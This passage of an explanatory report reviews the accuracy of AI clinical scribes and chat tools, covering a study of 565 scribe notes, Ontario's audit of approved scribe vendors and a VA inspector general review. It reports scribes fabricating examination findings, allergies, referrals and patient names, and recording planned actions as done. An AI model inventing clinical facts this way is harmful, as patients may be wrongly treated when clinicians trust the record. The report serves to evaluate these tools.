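In the preprint *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercially available scribes on 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recorded UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American consultations. The researchers wrote the other 40, most with details planted to cause errors. Two of the products used audio, while the third used transcripts and produced two notes for each, bringing the total to 565 notes.

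Language models did most of the checking. One model went through every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of mistake on each of the first 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to examine further. Two models from different companies then checked each of these against the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed.

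The panel upheld 618 findings, but many describe the same mistake found on different passes, and the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. At least one upheld error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31%, with a margin of error from 27% to 36%). For the UK consultations alone, 43% of notes had at least one.

Some of the mistakes could have been dangerous. One scribe recorded a paracetamol dose at half what the clinician had said. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin if the patient were having a heart attack.

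Two of the three scribes recorded examination findings from telephone consultations, in which the clinician could not have examined the patient. All three recorded some plans or options as if they had already been carried out. One note reported a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, and another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Mrs Pike's GP faced the same kind of error when "if the scan shows a clot" was recorded as a diagnosis.

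Clinicians who use scribes at work also commonly complain about medicine errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports that 18.5% of the safety-related comments users sent from inside a scribe app were about wrong medicine names, doses or instructions.

### How far to trust the one-in-three figure

To test their method, Fox and colleagues had one of the models review the same possible errors again in a fifth of the notes, with a looser instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before filing. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. Results also varied by model under the strict instruction, with one company's model flagging 55% of the notes when used alone and the other's flagging 28%.

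The "one in three" figure depends heavily on what the researchers decided to count. The strict figure is useful because the researchers graded most of the findings behind it (476 of 617) as likely to affect treatment or safety, though the filtering had already removed many minor ones. The 97% figure is closer to the share of notes that a careful colleague would want to change in some way.

A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of the 21 upheld findings she or he checked, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 that she saw. However, the two also accepted all 13 of the rejected findings that the researchers had mixed in. The samples are too small to show whether the panel rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them.

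Some test conditions may have made the scribes look worse than they would in a clinic. None had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name, age and sex. When these were missing from the audio, the scribes often made them up, and one named a patient "Gemzar" after a chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 25%. But the test consultations were also shorter and less messy than real ones, which made the task easier.

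The team works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that evaluation matters. Composo has published its prompts and all 618 findings, and anyone can rerun the method without buying its products. But it has not named the three scribes, so an NHS organisation can't tell whether it uses one of them.

The researchers also warn against ranking the products, even though the share of notes with an error ranged from 21% to 42% across them. The product with the lowest share was given transcripts, so it could not make speech-recognition errors. They cite an evaluation at Oxford University Hospitals in which accuracy depended on the type of clinical work and not on which of four products staff used. A trust that is satisfied with its scribe in a skin clinic should therefore test it again before using it on a noisy ward.

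### Why 1.5% and 31% are closer than they look

Both studies used the same collection of mock UK consultations, and much of the gap between their headline figures comes from the unit.

| Study | Type of error | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Unsupported content | Note sentence | 1.5% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Omission | Transcript sentence | 3.5% |
| Fox and colleagues, strict review | Any | Note | 31% |
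| Fox and colleagues, strict review | Omission | Note | 15% |
| Fox and colleagues, relaxed review of a sample | Any | Note | 97% |

As a share of notes, the figure in the first row is at most about 35%, not counting notes whose only fault is an omission. The studies also tested different software, differed in whether people or models did the checking, and set different thresholds for how serious a fault had to be. The similarity between 35% and 31% is therefore partly coincidence.

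The Asgari and Fox studies differ more on omissions, which made up 90% of the errors in the first and 23% in the second. Fox and colleagues looked hard for omissions, but their panel upheld only 6% of those proposed, compared with 25% of the proposed fabrications. A model can check whether a drug name appears in the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a patient's sick leave is a matter of opinion, and the panel had instructions to reject anything debatable. The panel also didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in a section where the next doctor would not look for it.

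Fox and colleagues cite a real-world pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. That is close to the 15% in the table, and is one of the few comparisons that use the same unit.

The NHS registry has the same problem. Fox and colleagues point out that NHS England expects organisations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions but has not set a standard for calculating it. Two suppliers could therefore truthfully report error rates of 2% and 30% even if the second had the better product. A buyer needs to ask how the supplier defined an error, who checked the notes, and what denominator it used, or could run the comparison itself. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model fees for all 565 notes, though a trust using real consultations would need approval to send the transcripts to outside companies.

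### How many errors clinicians notice

Neither study measured how many errors clinicians would have corrected before signing, but some evidence suggests that unaided readers notice only a fraction. Fox and colleagues describe a study by a scribe company in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24% of AI notes, while clinicians reading the same notes found them in 6%. Some of the extra errors may have been false alarms, but the gap is consistent with the planted-error experiment on patient messages, in which physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

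Fox and colleagues suggest that clinicians concentrate on the parts of the note where serious errors were most common: allergies and medicines, any examination the note describes, the patient's name and sex, the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud, and plans that the note records as done. Checking these takes about a minute. Nobody has tested whether this raises the detection rate, and a GP who reads only those lines might miss an error elsewhere.

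Checking the note with another model would mainly help catch content that the scribe added or changed. In a companion paper, the same team found that language models could usually tell notes with these errors from clean ones, but did little better than chance when something was missing. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note worked better, catching 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagging 3% of the clean ones. A practice could use this method as a second check, but clinicians would still have to spot the omissions in the other three quarters from memory.

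### Comparison with the notes clinicians write

NHS England lists more accurate records among the benefits of scribes. This is plausible, because clinicians often write notes from memory and make mistakes. Moramarco and colleagues found an average of one error and four omissions in each note written by a person. Asgari and colleagues cite this finding and argue that their best AI notes did better.

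That comparison is less favourable than it first appears because they quote only the major errors in their AI notes, while the figures for people include minor ones. With minor omissions included, their two best sets of AI notes averaged about 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note. Both figures are still below four, but research teams with different standards could easily differ by that much. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions.

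Other direct comparisons favour people. In a study by another scribe company, which Fox and colleagues summarise, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same appointments. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults, so the finding that more AI notes contained hallucinations is fairly convincing. The 20% figure is harder to accept at face value, as reviewers may have counted as hallucinations things the physician knew but had not said aloud.

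Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison without that conflict, also summarised by Fox and colleagues. Eleven scribes and 18 human note-takers documented the same five standardised primary care cases, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes on every aspect of quality. The raters used a version of a scale on which two people scoring the same note have barely agreed in the past. Having 30 raters evens out some of that noise, so a difference on every aspect is still meaningful. But five cases are few, and note-takers in a study may write more carefully than a GP who is running late.

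The largest randomised trial cannot show whether AI scribes make records more accurate, because it surveyed physicians about errors and did not audit the notes. It compared two scribes with ordinary note-writing and covered more than 48,000 visits with a scribe. The studies that did examine notes mostly judged AI drafts before a clinician had corrected them, which overstates the errors in final notes if review works well. Even allowing for that, these studies give little support to the claim that scribes improve accuracy. The evidence that scribes save time is considerably stronger.

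## Ontario's approval of 20 AI scribes: what the auditor found

NHS England relies on suppliers to show that their scribes work, whereas Ontario tested scribes before approving them. All 20 products it approved had made mistakes in the test. Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, published the results on 12 May 2026 in a special report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*.

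Ontario's health ministry started and partly funded the AI scribe programme. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved vendors, and the arrangement took effect in April 2025. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy from the list or choose another product. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that physicians had an assurance that approved products met provincial requirements for "clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". A family doctor with no time to test software had good reason to rely on that assurance.

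### Two recordings and 20 products

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and the bidders sent back the notes their scribes produced. Medical professionals from Ontario Health, a provincial agency, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools, judged whether each note was accurate and complete. Spence's team reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 products that won approval.

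| Problem in the notes | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Fabricated content | 9 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed some or all of these details in both notes | 6 |

The audit's text defines the error in the first row, found in 12 products, only as recording the wrong drug. A chart in the audit labels it "incorrect information", which could mean any wrong detail. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarises a talk by Spence, also describes the category more broadly. If the notes contained other wrong details, such as a wrong dose, Spence did not count them separately.

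The same chart shows only six products with incomplete notes, the six that fell short on both recordings. The 17 that fell short on at least one are more relevant to patients, because someone who tells a doctor about their depression needs the scribe to record it at that visit, even if the product did better with another patient.

Some of the fabricated notes included therapy referrals or blood test orders that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Others contained the statement "no masses found", although nobody had discussed masses. A doctor who read that later might put off a scan, believing a colleague had already checked for a lump.

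These figures count products, so they do not give an error rate per note. They are still worse than other research would suggest. If one note in three contained an error, as Fox and colleagues found under their strict review, almost half of the products should have produced two notes without an error. The Ontario evaluators may have counted smaller errors, or the recordings may have been unusually hard. All the products processed the same audio, so one mumbled drug name could explain many of the 12 wrong drugs.

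The province also did not watch vendors produce the test notes. Vendors did this offline and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. Spence pointed out that a vendor could have run a recording several times or altered the note, which would make its scribe look more accurate than it is.

Participants at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting noted that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025. The products have changed since then and may well make fewer mistakes now, but Ontario would have to repeat the test to find out.

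### How a scribe with no marks for accuracy could pass

Supply Ontario chose vendors in two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Vendors that made this declaration went on to a second stage, scored out of 530 points, with a pass mark of 371.

The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total. Controls against bias, such as errors with particular accents, were worth 2%, and the vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 30%. No category had a minimum score. The table uses the average scores of the 20 approved vendors to show how a typical vendor would have fared with zero points for accuracy.

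| Criterion | Maximum | Average approved vendor | Same vendor, no marks for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 83 |
| Security controls and reports | 93 | 55 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Note formats, languages and similar features | 47 | 43 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 | 23 |
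| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 393 |

The vendor in the last column passes by 22 points. A vendor with perfectly accurate notes but no marks for presence in Ontario could have scored at most 371 points (530 − 159), and would have needed full marks in every other category to pass.

Supply Ontario awarded points for local presence based on factors such as ownership, headquarters, partnerships and experience in the province. It scored keeping patients' data in Canada separately, under privacy. A government may have good reasons to favour local companies, which may also offer better support. Vendors could also earn more than twice as many points for accepting the standard contract unchanged as for writing accurate notes.

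The 4% slightly understates the attention to accuracy, because the category for note formats also covered whether vendors monitor and improve their notes. The audit also does not show that any approved vendor scored zero for accuracy. The more practical problem is that vendors had little to gain from being more accurate. A typical vendor was already 34 points above the pass mark, and raising its accuracy score from 12 to a perfect 20 would have added eight more.

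Raza and Spithoff consider the reliance on vendors' own claims a bigger finding than the fabrications. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security audit or certification, and five did not supply the required assessments of security threats and privacy risks. The two doctors add that the Investigative Journalism Foundation found one approved vendor using testimonials from nonexistent doctors.

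### What a forced confirmation would prove

OntarioMD told doctors in its guidelines to review the notes. The doctors' regulator also holds them responsible for the accuracy of each note and tells them to review it before accepting it (CPSO, 2024). But the approved scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed the notes. Spence recommended that Supply Ontario require scribes to include this confirmation.

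A forced confirmation would stop notes from entering the record without anyone approving them, and would show who approved each note and when. A clinic could also list the notes still waiting for approval at the end of the day, including those of a doctor who had gone home sick.

Confirming a note with a click would not prove that the doctor had read it. Clicking takes a second, and after a few weeks it would probably feel like part of closing the file. Even a doctor who reads the note can confirm a mistake. Mrs Pike's GP could have read "Deep vein thrombosis, left leg", remembered discussing a clot and clicked. In the London case, the reviewer who noticed the false diagnoses but saved the wrong version could have confirmed that version too.

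The times in the software's log would be better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. Reading a 400-word note takes well over a minute, so a doctor who opens one and confirms it four seconds later has not read it. If four minutes pass between opening and confirming, the doctor may have read the note carefully or may have answered the phone. A clinic could use very short gaps to find out where doctors are too rushed to check. If it used them to discipline doctors, they would soon learn to leave notes open longer.

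A confirmation could also make it easier to blame the doctor for a mistake without making the mistake easier to find. It would probably help patients more if it covered specific items. For example, the scribe could show each drug and dose separately and ask whether the doctor prescribed it, which targets the error that 12 of the products made. Missing mental health details are harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to confirm. The software could ask whether the patient raised anything else, although a tired doctor might answer "no" out of habit. Supply Ontario could test both ideas by planting errors in notes before making either compulsory.

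### "No reports of patient harm"

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed Spence's conclusions. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* reports that he said the errors arose only in a testing phase that was "not actually in operational use with doctors", and that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that officials also said about 5,000 physicians in the province use scribes and that there had been no reports of patient harm linked to them.

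The errors came from a test, as Crawford said, but Supply Ontario then approved the products that made them, and doctors were already using scribes when he spoke. He said these doctors were saving five to seven hours a week. Spence said her doctor had used a scribe at a recent appointment and that she had asked the doctor to check the transcript afterwards. The fact that the errors came from a test is reassuring only if someone makes sure vendors fix them before the products are used with patients, and Spence's report does not describe any such step.

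No one can verify that doctors always review the notes if the software does not have to record whether they do. Many doctors seem to take reviewing seriously. Physicians told the journalist Wendy Glauser that scribes are accurate when combined with a physician's review. Doctors checking these notes have an advantage over someone checking a reply to a stranger's message, because they were in the room with the patient. But doctors know only about the errors they caught, and physicians in the planted-error experiment missed most of the errors.

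Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) also argue in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy. Patients may find it hard to follow their advice to refuse scribes, since a participant at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting said a physician had declined to see a patient who asked not to have one.

The absence of reported harm would be strong evidence if harm were likely to be reported. Suppose a scribe records the wrong blood pressure drug and the doctor misses it. Two months later a colleague renews the prescription from the note, and the patient becomes dizzy and falls. For this to become known as harm from a scribe, Ontario would need:

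- someone who suspects the drug and finds out that the first doctor had prescribed a different one
- a provenance tag on the note, so that this person knows a scribe wrote it
- the original draft or the recording, to show that the scribe made the mistake and not the doctor
- a place to report clinical errors by scribes, which staff and patients know about
- an organisation that compares reports from different clinics by product and version.

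If any of these is missing, the case will probably be recorded as a fall or a prescribing error. Supply Ontario asked bidders how they handle incidents, but the audit's description of the criteria mentions only privacy breaches and security incidents.

A privacy breach that Spence describes shows that problems are much easier to learn of when there is somewhere to report them. In September 2024, an AI transcription tool that an Ontario hospital had not approved recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The province's privacy commissioner received a report that December. People who receive notes they should not have can see at once that something is wrong, but people rarely notice so quickly when a patient's file contains a plausible but incorrect drug name.

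Individual doctors also see too few of the notes to spot a pattern easily. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, runs a national scribe programme with about 10,000 clinicians and 1.2 million patient encounters a month, or roughly 120 per clinician. At that rate, Ontario's 5,000 physicians would produce about 600,000 notes a month. If one note in 10,000 contributed to harm (a rate invented for illustration), 60 patients would be affected every month. But each physician would have such a case only about once in seven years, so a physician could honestly report that their scribe had never hurt anyone.

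The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry on the scribes, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), but it is based on the audit, not on a case from patient care.

This doesn't mean that Ontario's scribes are hurting people. Pharmacists and patients catch some mistakes, and serious harm may be very rare. If patients agreed, the province could get much better evidence by having reviewers compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings. If they checked 3,000 notes and found no serious drug errors, Ontario could be fairly confident that fewer than one note in 1,000 contains one.

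### What Supply Ontario agreed to change

Spence made five recommendations to Supply Ontario, several of them in two parts. The agency agreed with four and partly agreed with the fifth, but in some of its replies it promised less than she asked for.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias | Rejected: the current weighting is appropriate |
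| Set minimum scores for these criteria | Agreed, for future AI systems |
| Learn from standards in other jurisdictions | Agreed, but will review guidelines from Ontario's own privacy commissioner |
| Make scribes require confirmation of review | Agreed to work with vendors on whether this is feasible in future purchases |
| Obtain outside security reports every year | Agreed, and now in all current scribe contracts |
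| Require evidence of bias testing | Agreed, for future purchases |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed to "consider" them |

Supply Ontario rejected heavier weighting, arguing that the mandatory requirements should count as well as the scores. This argument is weaker because it did not verify that vendors met those requirements. Vendors only had to declare in the first stage that they complied, so the requirements did little to separate accurate scribes from inaccurate ones.

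Minimum scores could matter more than weighting because Supply Ontario was making a list of acceptable products, not choosing a single winner. A minimum of 15 out of 20 for accuracy would exclude an inaccurate scribe even if accuracy carried few points. The agency says its minimum scores will ensure an emphasis on "security and privacy controls" but doesn't mention accuracy. Unless it also sets a minimum for accuracy, the vendor in the worked example could still pass.

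Spence cited England as a model because NHS England's 2025 guidance told organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. That comparison is now weaker, because the MHRA now considers that some scribes are not medical devices. Scribes also generally fall outside Canada's medical device rules, according to the C.D. Howe Institute.

Infoway's national programme, which drew on Ontario's work, is a more useful model for Supply Ontario's testing because it included live demonstrations when assessing vendors. In the programme's evaluation, about 90% of clinicians considered their scribe valuable and roughly three quarters reported saving time, but these figures don't measure whether clinicians catch the scribe's mistakes.

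Supply Ontario's list of approved products, *Tender-20123*, now has at least 25 entries, up from the 20 that Spence examined. It has no information on when or how the agency tested the additions. The entries describe features and benefits, and one vendor calls its product "one of the most accurate AI scribes available". The audit does not name the products behind each error either, so doctors cannot look up whether their scribe was one of the 12 that recorded the wrong drug.

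The government says it has acted on some of the recommendations, but Spence's office has not yet checked. The office plans to follow up in two years, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Ontario Auditor General Releases Four Special Reports* (2026). No earlier follow-up on scribes is known. CP24's *Ontario auditor general releasing annual report on subway routes, animal welfare* (2026) listed only subway routes, animal welfare and childhood immunizations as subjects for the annual report of 1 December.

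Supply Ontario is also leading a larger purchase, a single electronic record system for primary care across the province. Raza and Spithoff want it to apply the lessons from the scribes before it buys the system. With a shared record, any clinic could see a patient's medicines, including any that a scribe had recorded incorrectly.

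## Chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs: clinical use without error tracking

Ontario gave accuracy little weight when it approved AI scribes, but it did test them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) let clinical staff use two general-purpose chat tools without requiring such a test, and it cannot tell which notes in patients' records came from those tools.

VA's health arm, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), is the largest health system in the United States. Its 171 medical centres and more than 1,000 outpatient clinics serve about 9 million veterans a year, according to Military Times' *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* (2026). VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog, began reviewing the chat tools in October 2025. It considered one early finding serious enough to publish on 15 January 2026 in a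 short memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June.

The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, internal documents and meeting minutes. They did not report comparing any AI-drafted notes with what happened at the visit. They describe no case in which a chat tool harmed a veteran, but their main finding is that VA would probably not know about such harm.

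### Two chat tools and 135 shared prompts

VA built one of the tools, VA GPT, and provides the other, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, to all staff. It allows staff to use both with patients' health information. A clinician pastes in material such as old notes or a visit transcript and adds a prompt, a written instruction for what the tool should produce. The clinician can then copy the result into the patient's record. At the time of the review, neither tool could search the web, so their information was out of date. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

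VA OIG found no way to measure how much staff use the tools for clinical work. As a rough sign of interest, it counted the people active on VA's two AI discussion sites over 90 days, 10,997 on one and 4,835 on the other. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post, suggests that they added the two counts. That sum counts anyone active on both sites twice, and people can join a discussion about AI without using it to write notes. Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) gives a figure of more than 50,000 staff, but that covers all commercial AI products, including a grammar checker and a programming assistant.

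The best evidence of clinical use comes from an app that two VHA employees built so that colleagues could share prompts. Staff had uploaded 135 prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 as clinical. Of these, 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising patient care and six for other purposes. Notes and summaries made up about 92% of the clinical prompts, but their share of clinical use could be different, because one prompt may have hundreds of users and another none. Staff who share prompts are probably also more enthusiastic about the tools than most.

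Sharing prompts saves effort but also spreads their faults. For example, a prompt that asks for complete examination findings could lead the tool to fabricate normal results for an examination that never happened. VA provided general training, tips on writing prompts and places to store them, but did not select or test the prompts. The inspectors cite the error rates that Asgari and colleagues measured in AI-written notes, and recommend testing prompts because those rates depended heavily on the instructions. One VA AI leader told the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

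### The federal rule for high-impact AI

A rule from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies are run, should have settled how closely to oversee the tools. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21; Vought, 2025) instructs agencies to adopt AI quickly but to apply a minimum set of safeguards to "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their health.

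Agencies have to do seven things for each high-impact use:

- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help develop the AI reviews and the person accepting the risk signs
- monitor its performance and look for harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
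- offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a human review and, where appropriate, an appeal
- collect feedback from users and the public.

Vought gave agencies 365 days to document these safeguards, which made the deadline 3 April 2026. An agency must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

In 2025, VA classified its Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact but not its chat tools, although most of the clinical prompts that staff shared served a function similar to the scribe's.

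| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool works from | Conversation during the visit | Text that staff paste in, such as a transcript |
| What it produces | Draft note | Draft note, summary or other text |
| High-impact class | Yes | No |
| Testing before use | Required | Not required |
| Ongoing monitoring | Required | Not required |
| Training | Specific to the tool | General training and tips |
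| Human oversight | Required | Left to each user |

Vought exempts small, short pilots under certain conditions, but VA applied these safeguards while it was still piloting the scribe. A tool in limited use therefore had more protection than tools that any clinician could open.

The table compares requirements, not accuracy. The scribe may well make more mistakes than VA GPT, because it has to interpret speech before writing. But VA has to monitor the scribe, so it has a chance of noticing recurring mistakes.

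The high-impact class applies to a use of AI, not to a product. Drafting a staff newsletter with Copilot Chat does not affect anyone's health, but summarising a patient's heart problems before a decision about surgery could. VA seems to have classified each chat tool as a whole, which works poorly when the same tool can be used for both tasks.

VA also did not record an exception for clinical use. Under the OMB memorandum, agencies should presume AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for diagnosing patients, assessing their risks or treating them. An official who decides otherwise must explain why in writing. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA's 2025 inventory of AI uses had a category for these exceptions. VA listed 215 uses as high-impact, 152 as not high-impact and none as exceptions.

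### The comparison with search engines

VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and stressed that users are responsible for how they use the tools. The comparison is fair for some tasks. A doctor who looks up a drug's side effects has to judge the answer whether it comes from a search engine or a chat tool, and few people would expect a hospital to test a search engine before letting its doctors use it.

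VA OIG called the comparison to a search engine flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool combines and rewrites its sources to produce something new, such as a record entry drafted from a transcript. This output is harder to check than a search result, which leads to a page with an author and a date, because a draft note can mix what the patient said with details the tool added, without marking which is which. The tool's text can also go into the patient's record, where the next clinician may act on it.

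VA made a different and better argument in public. After the January memorandum, an official told Nextgov/FCW that "clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care. This argument is better because Vought accepts that AI can play a part in an important decision without being a principal basis for it. For example, a doctor who examined a patient and chose a treatment did not base that choice on a note drafted afterwards.

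A use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. For example, colleagues who were not at the visit may base their own decisions on the note. Summaries are a clearer example, because a doctor who reads half a page from VA GPT instead of 200 pages of records is relying on the AI to choose what matters.

VA's classification of its scribe as high-impact also undermines the argument, because clinicians who use the scribe still decide on treatment themselves. VA's leaders would have to explain why a note drafted by the scribe affects care more than a similar note drafted by VA GPT.

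The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for the report. They decided that this was not a high-impact use because the AI was not the principal basis for their decisions, so they accept the distinction VA relies on. But they used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, which VA did not require for patients' notes, and they checked the output against the source material. WMAR-2 News reported in *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* that VA's health system in Maryland did not answer when the outlet asked whether clinicians had to verify AI text before using it in a record.

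### How an AI error would be filed under another cause

VHA collects reports of medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which it shares with the military's Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

Staff who filed a report chose a cause from a drop-down list that had no entry for AI. In 2025, VHA's National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Health Agency to add one, but the request did not lead to a formal decision. VA also had no provenance tag or other way to identify records that staff had created with AI. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a patient safety manager might file an incident by its outcome without identifying a chat tool's role, and said, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

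An invented case shows how this could happen. Robert Hale, a veteran with diabetes, injects 40 units of insulin every evening. His blood sugar has been dropping too low at night, so his doctor reduces the dose to 30 units.

1. The doctor pastes her rough notes and the note from his previous visit into VA GPT, along with a prompt from the sharing app. The draft gives the old dose of 40 units. She is running late, misses the mistake and signs the note.
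2. The note goes into the record under her name. Nothing marks it as AI text, so it looks like any note she typed herself.
3. A month later Mr Hale phones because he has forgotten his new dose. A nurse reads the note and tells him 40 units. That night his blood sugar drops, and he falls and breaks his wrist.
4. A member of staff reports the fall. The patient safety manager finds the wrong dose in the note and files the incident as a medication error.
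5. Someone asks the doctor what went wrong. She has written several hundred notes since then, doesn't remember using VA GPT for this one and assumes she copied the old dose by mistake.
6. An inspector later searches the system for mentions of AI. Mr Hale's case does not come up.

That report would be accurate, since he fell and the note contained the wrong dose. But VA would probably respond by reminding staff to take care with insulin. Other clinicians would keep using the same prompt, which might also pick up old doses from their patients' notes.

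Inspector General Cheryl Mason told WMAR-2 News that each VA clinician was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem with AI. A clinician who recognised such a problem could still describe it in the text of a report. The inspectors' search suggests that nobody had, or that clinicians had used words the search did not pick up. The inspectors do not list their search terms, and a search for "AI" could miss a report that mentioned only "Copilot".

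### Why zero reports does not mean zero errors

An AI error appears in such a search only if someone notices the harm or near miss, reports it, realises that AI was involved and writes that down. Suppose chat tools contribute to 500 incidents a year. Staff report one in ten of them, someone recognises the AI's role in one in 20 of those reports, and half of the people who recognise it mention it. These rates are invented for illustration. The expected number of reports that mention AI is:

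500 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.25 a year

If reports arrive at random around that average, about 29% of years will have none. If people recognise the AI's role in only one report in 100, the average falls to 0.25 and about 78% of years will have none. A search would then usually find nothing, even with 500 incidents a year.

VA's count of zero is also suspicious because the search was not limited to chat tools. VA's inventory lists 367 AI uses, and health and medicine make up the largest category. Some help clinicians interpret scans or identify patients at risk. It is unlikely that none of these tools had ever contributed to a near miss, or that staff had never blamed one unfairly. A more plausible explanation is that people who file safety reports rarely think to mention AI.

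None of this shows that the chat tools cause many incidents, but VA has little reason to conclude from the count of zero that incidents are rare.

### Why VA's leaders chose light oversight

VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put fast access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to minimize bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

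VA had good reasons for some of its approach. Staff can ask a chat tool for almost anything, so VA could not test every use in advance, and many uses, such as rewording a leaflet, carry little risk. Slow approval might also have led clinicians to paste patients' details into public chatbots, a danger that the UK's data protection regulator raised about hospital summaries. The teams in charge were also small. According to the VA OIG memorandum, VHA's National AI Institute, which helped run the rollout, had three staff.

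VA was also under pressure to move quickly. Vought told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back innovation and to let officials accept risks at "the lowest appropriate level", which is close to the leader's own wording. Harris (2025) testified for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, in *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*. She reported that VA officials saw existing federal policy as a possible obstacle to adopting generative AI, and that approvals had delayed their purchases of commercial tools. Meanwhile, VA's reported AI uses rose from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024.

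However, the OMB memorandum gives the power to accept risk to "trained and accountable agency officials", so it does not support leaving the risk to each clinician. Mr Hale's doctor is accountable for his care, but without data on how often VA GPT gets a dose wrong, she cannot judge whether its risks are acceptable for VA's patients in general.

The safeguards could also have been lighter than the leaders seem to have feared. Vought encourages agencies to streamline approval for closely related uses with similar risks. VA could have built on its assessment of the scribe and tested a few standard prompts for notes and summaries, rather than every question staff might ask.

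VA's chief AI officer could have waived a safeguard by finding in writing that it would increase overall risks or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer has to renew a waiver every year, and the agency has to publish a summary of it. Because VA did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, it did not have to apply the safeguards or explain publicly why it had skipped them.

Calling the patient safety centre before the rollout would have been even easier. It would hardly have delayed anyone's access, and the centre might have started work on reporting earlier. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that the centre should be involved "even for awareness", but reported only one meeting about AI with the VHA office responsible for digital health. Attempts to set up closer contact had not led to a joint working group.

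### The recommendations and VA's plans

VA OIG made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs VHA. John Bartrum, who then held the post, replied on 19 May 2026 and set a target date of April 2027 for all three.

| Recommendation | Response | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
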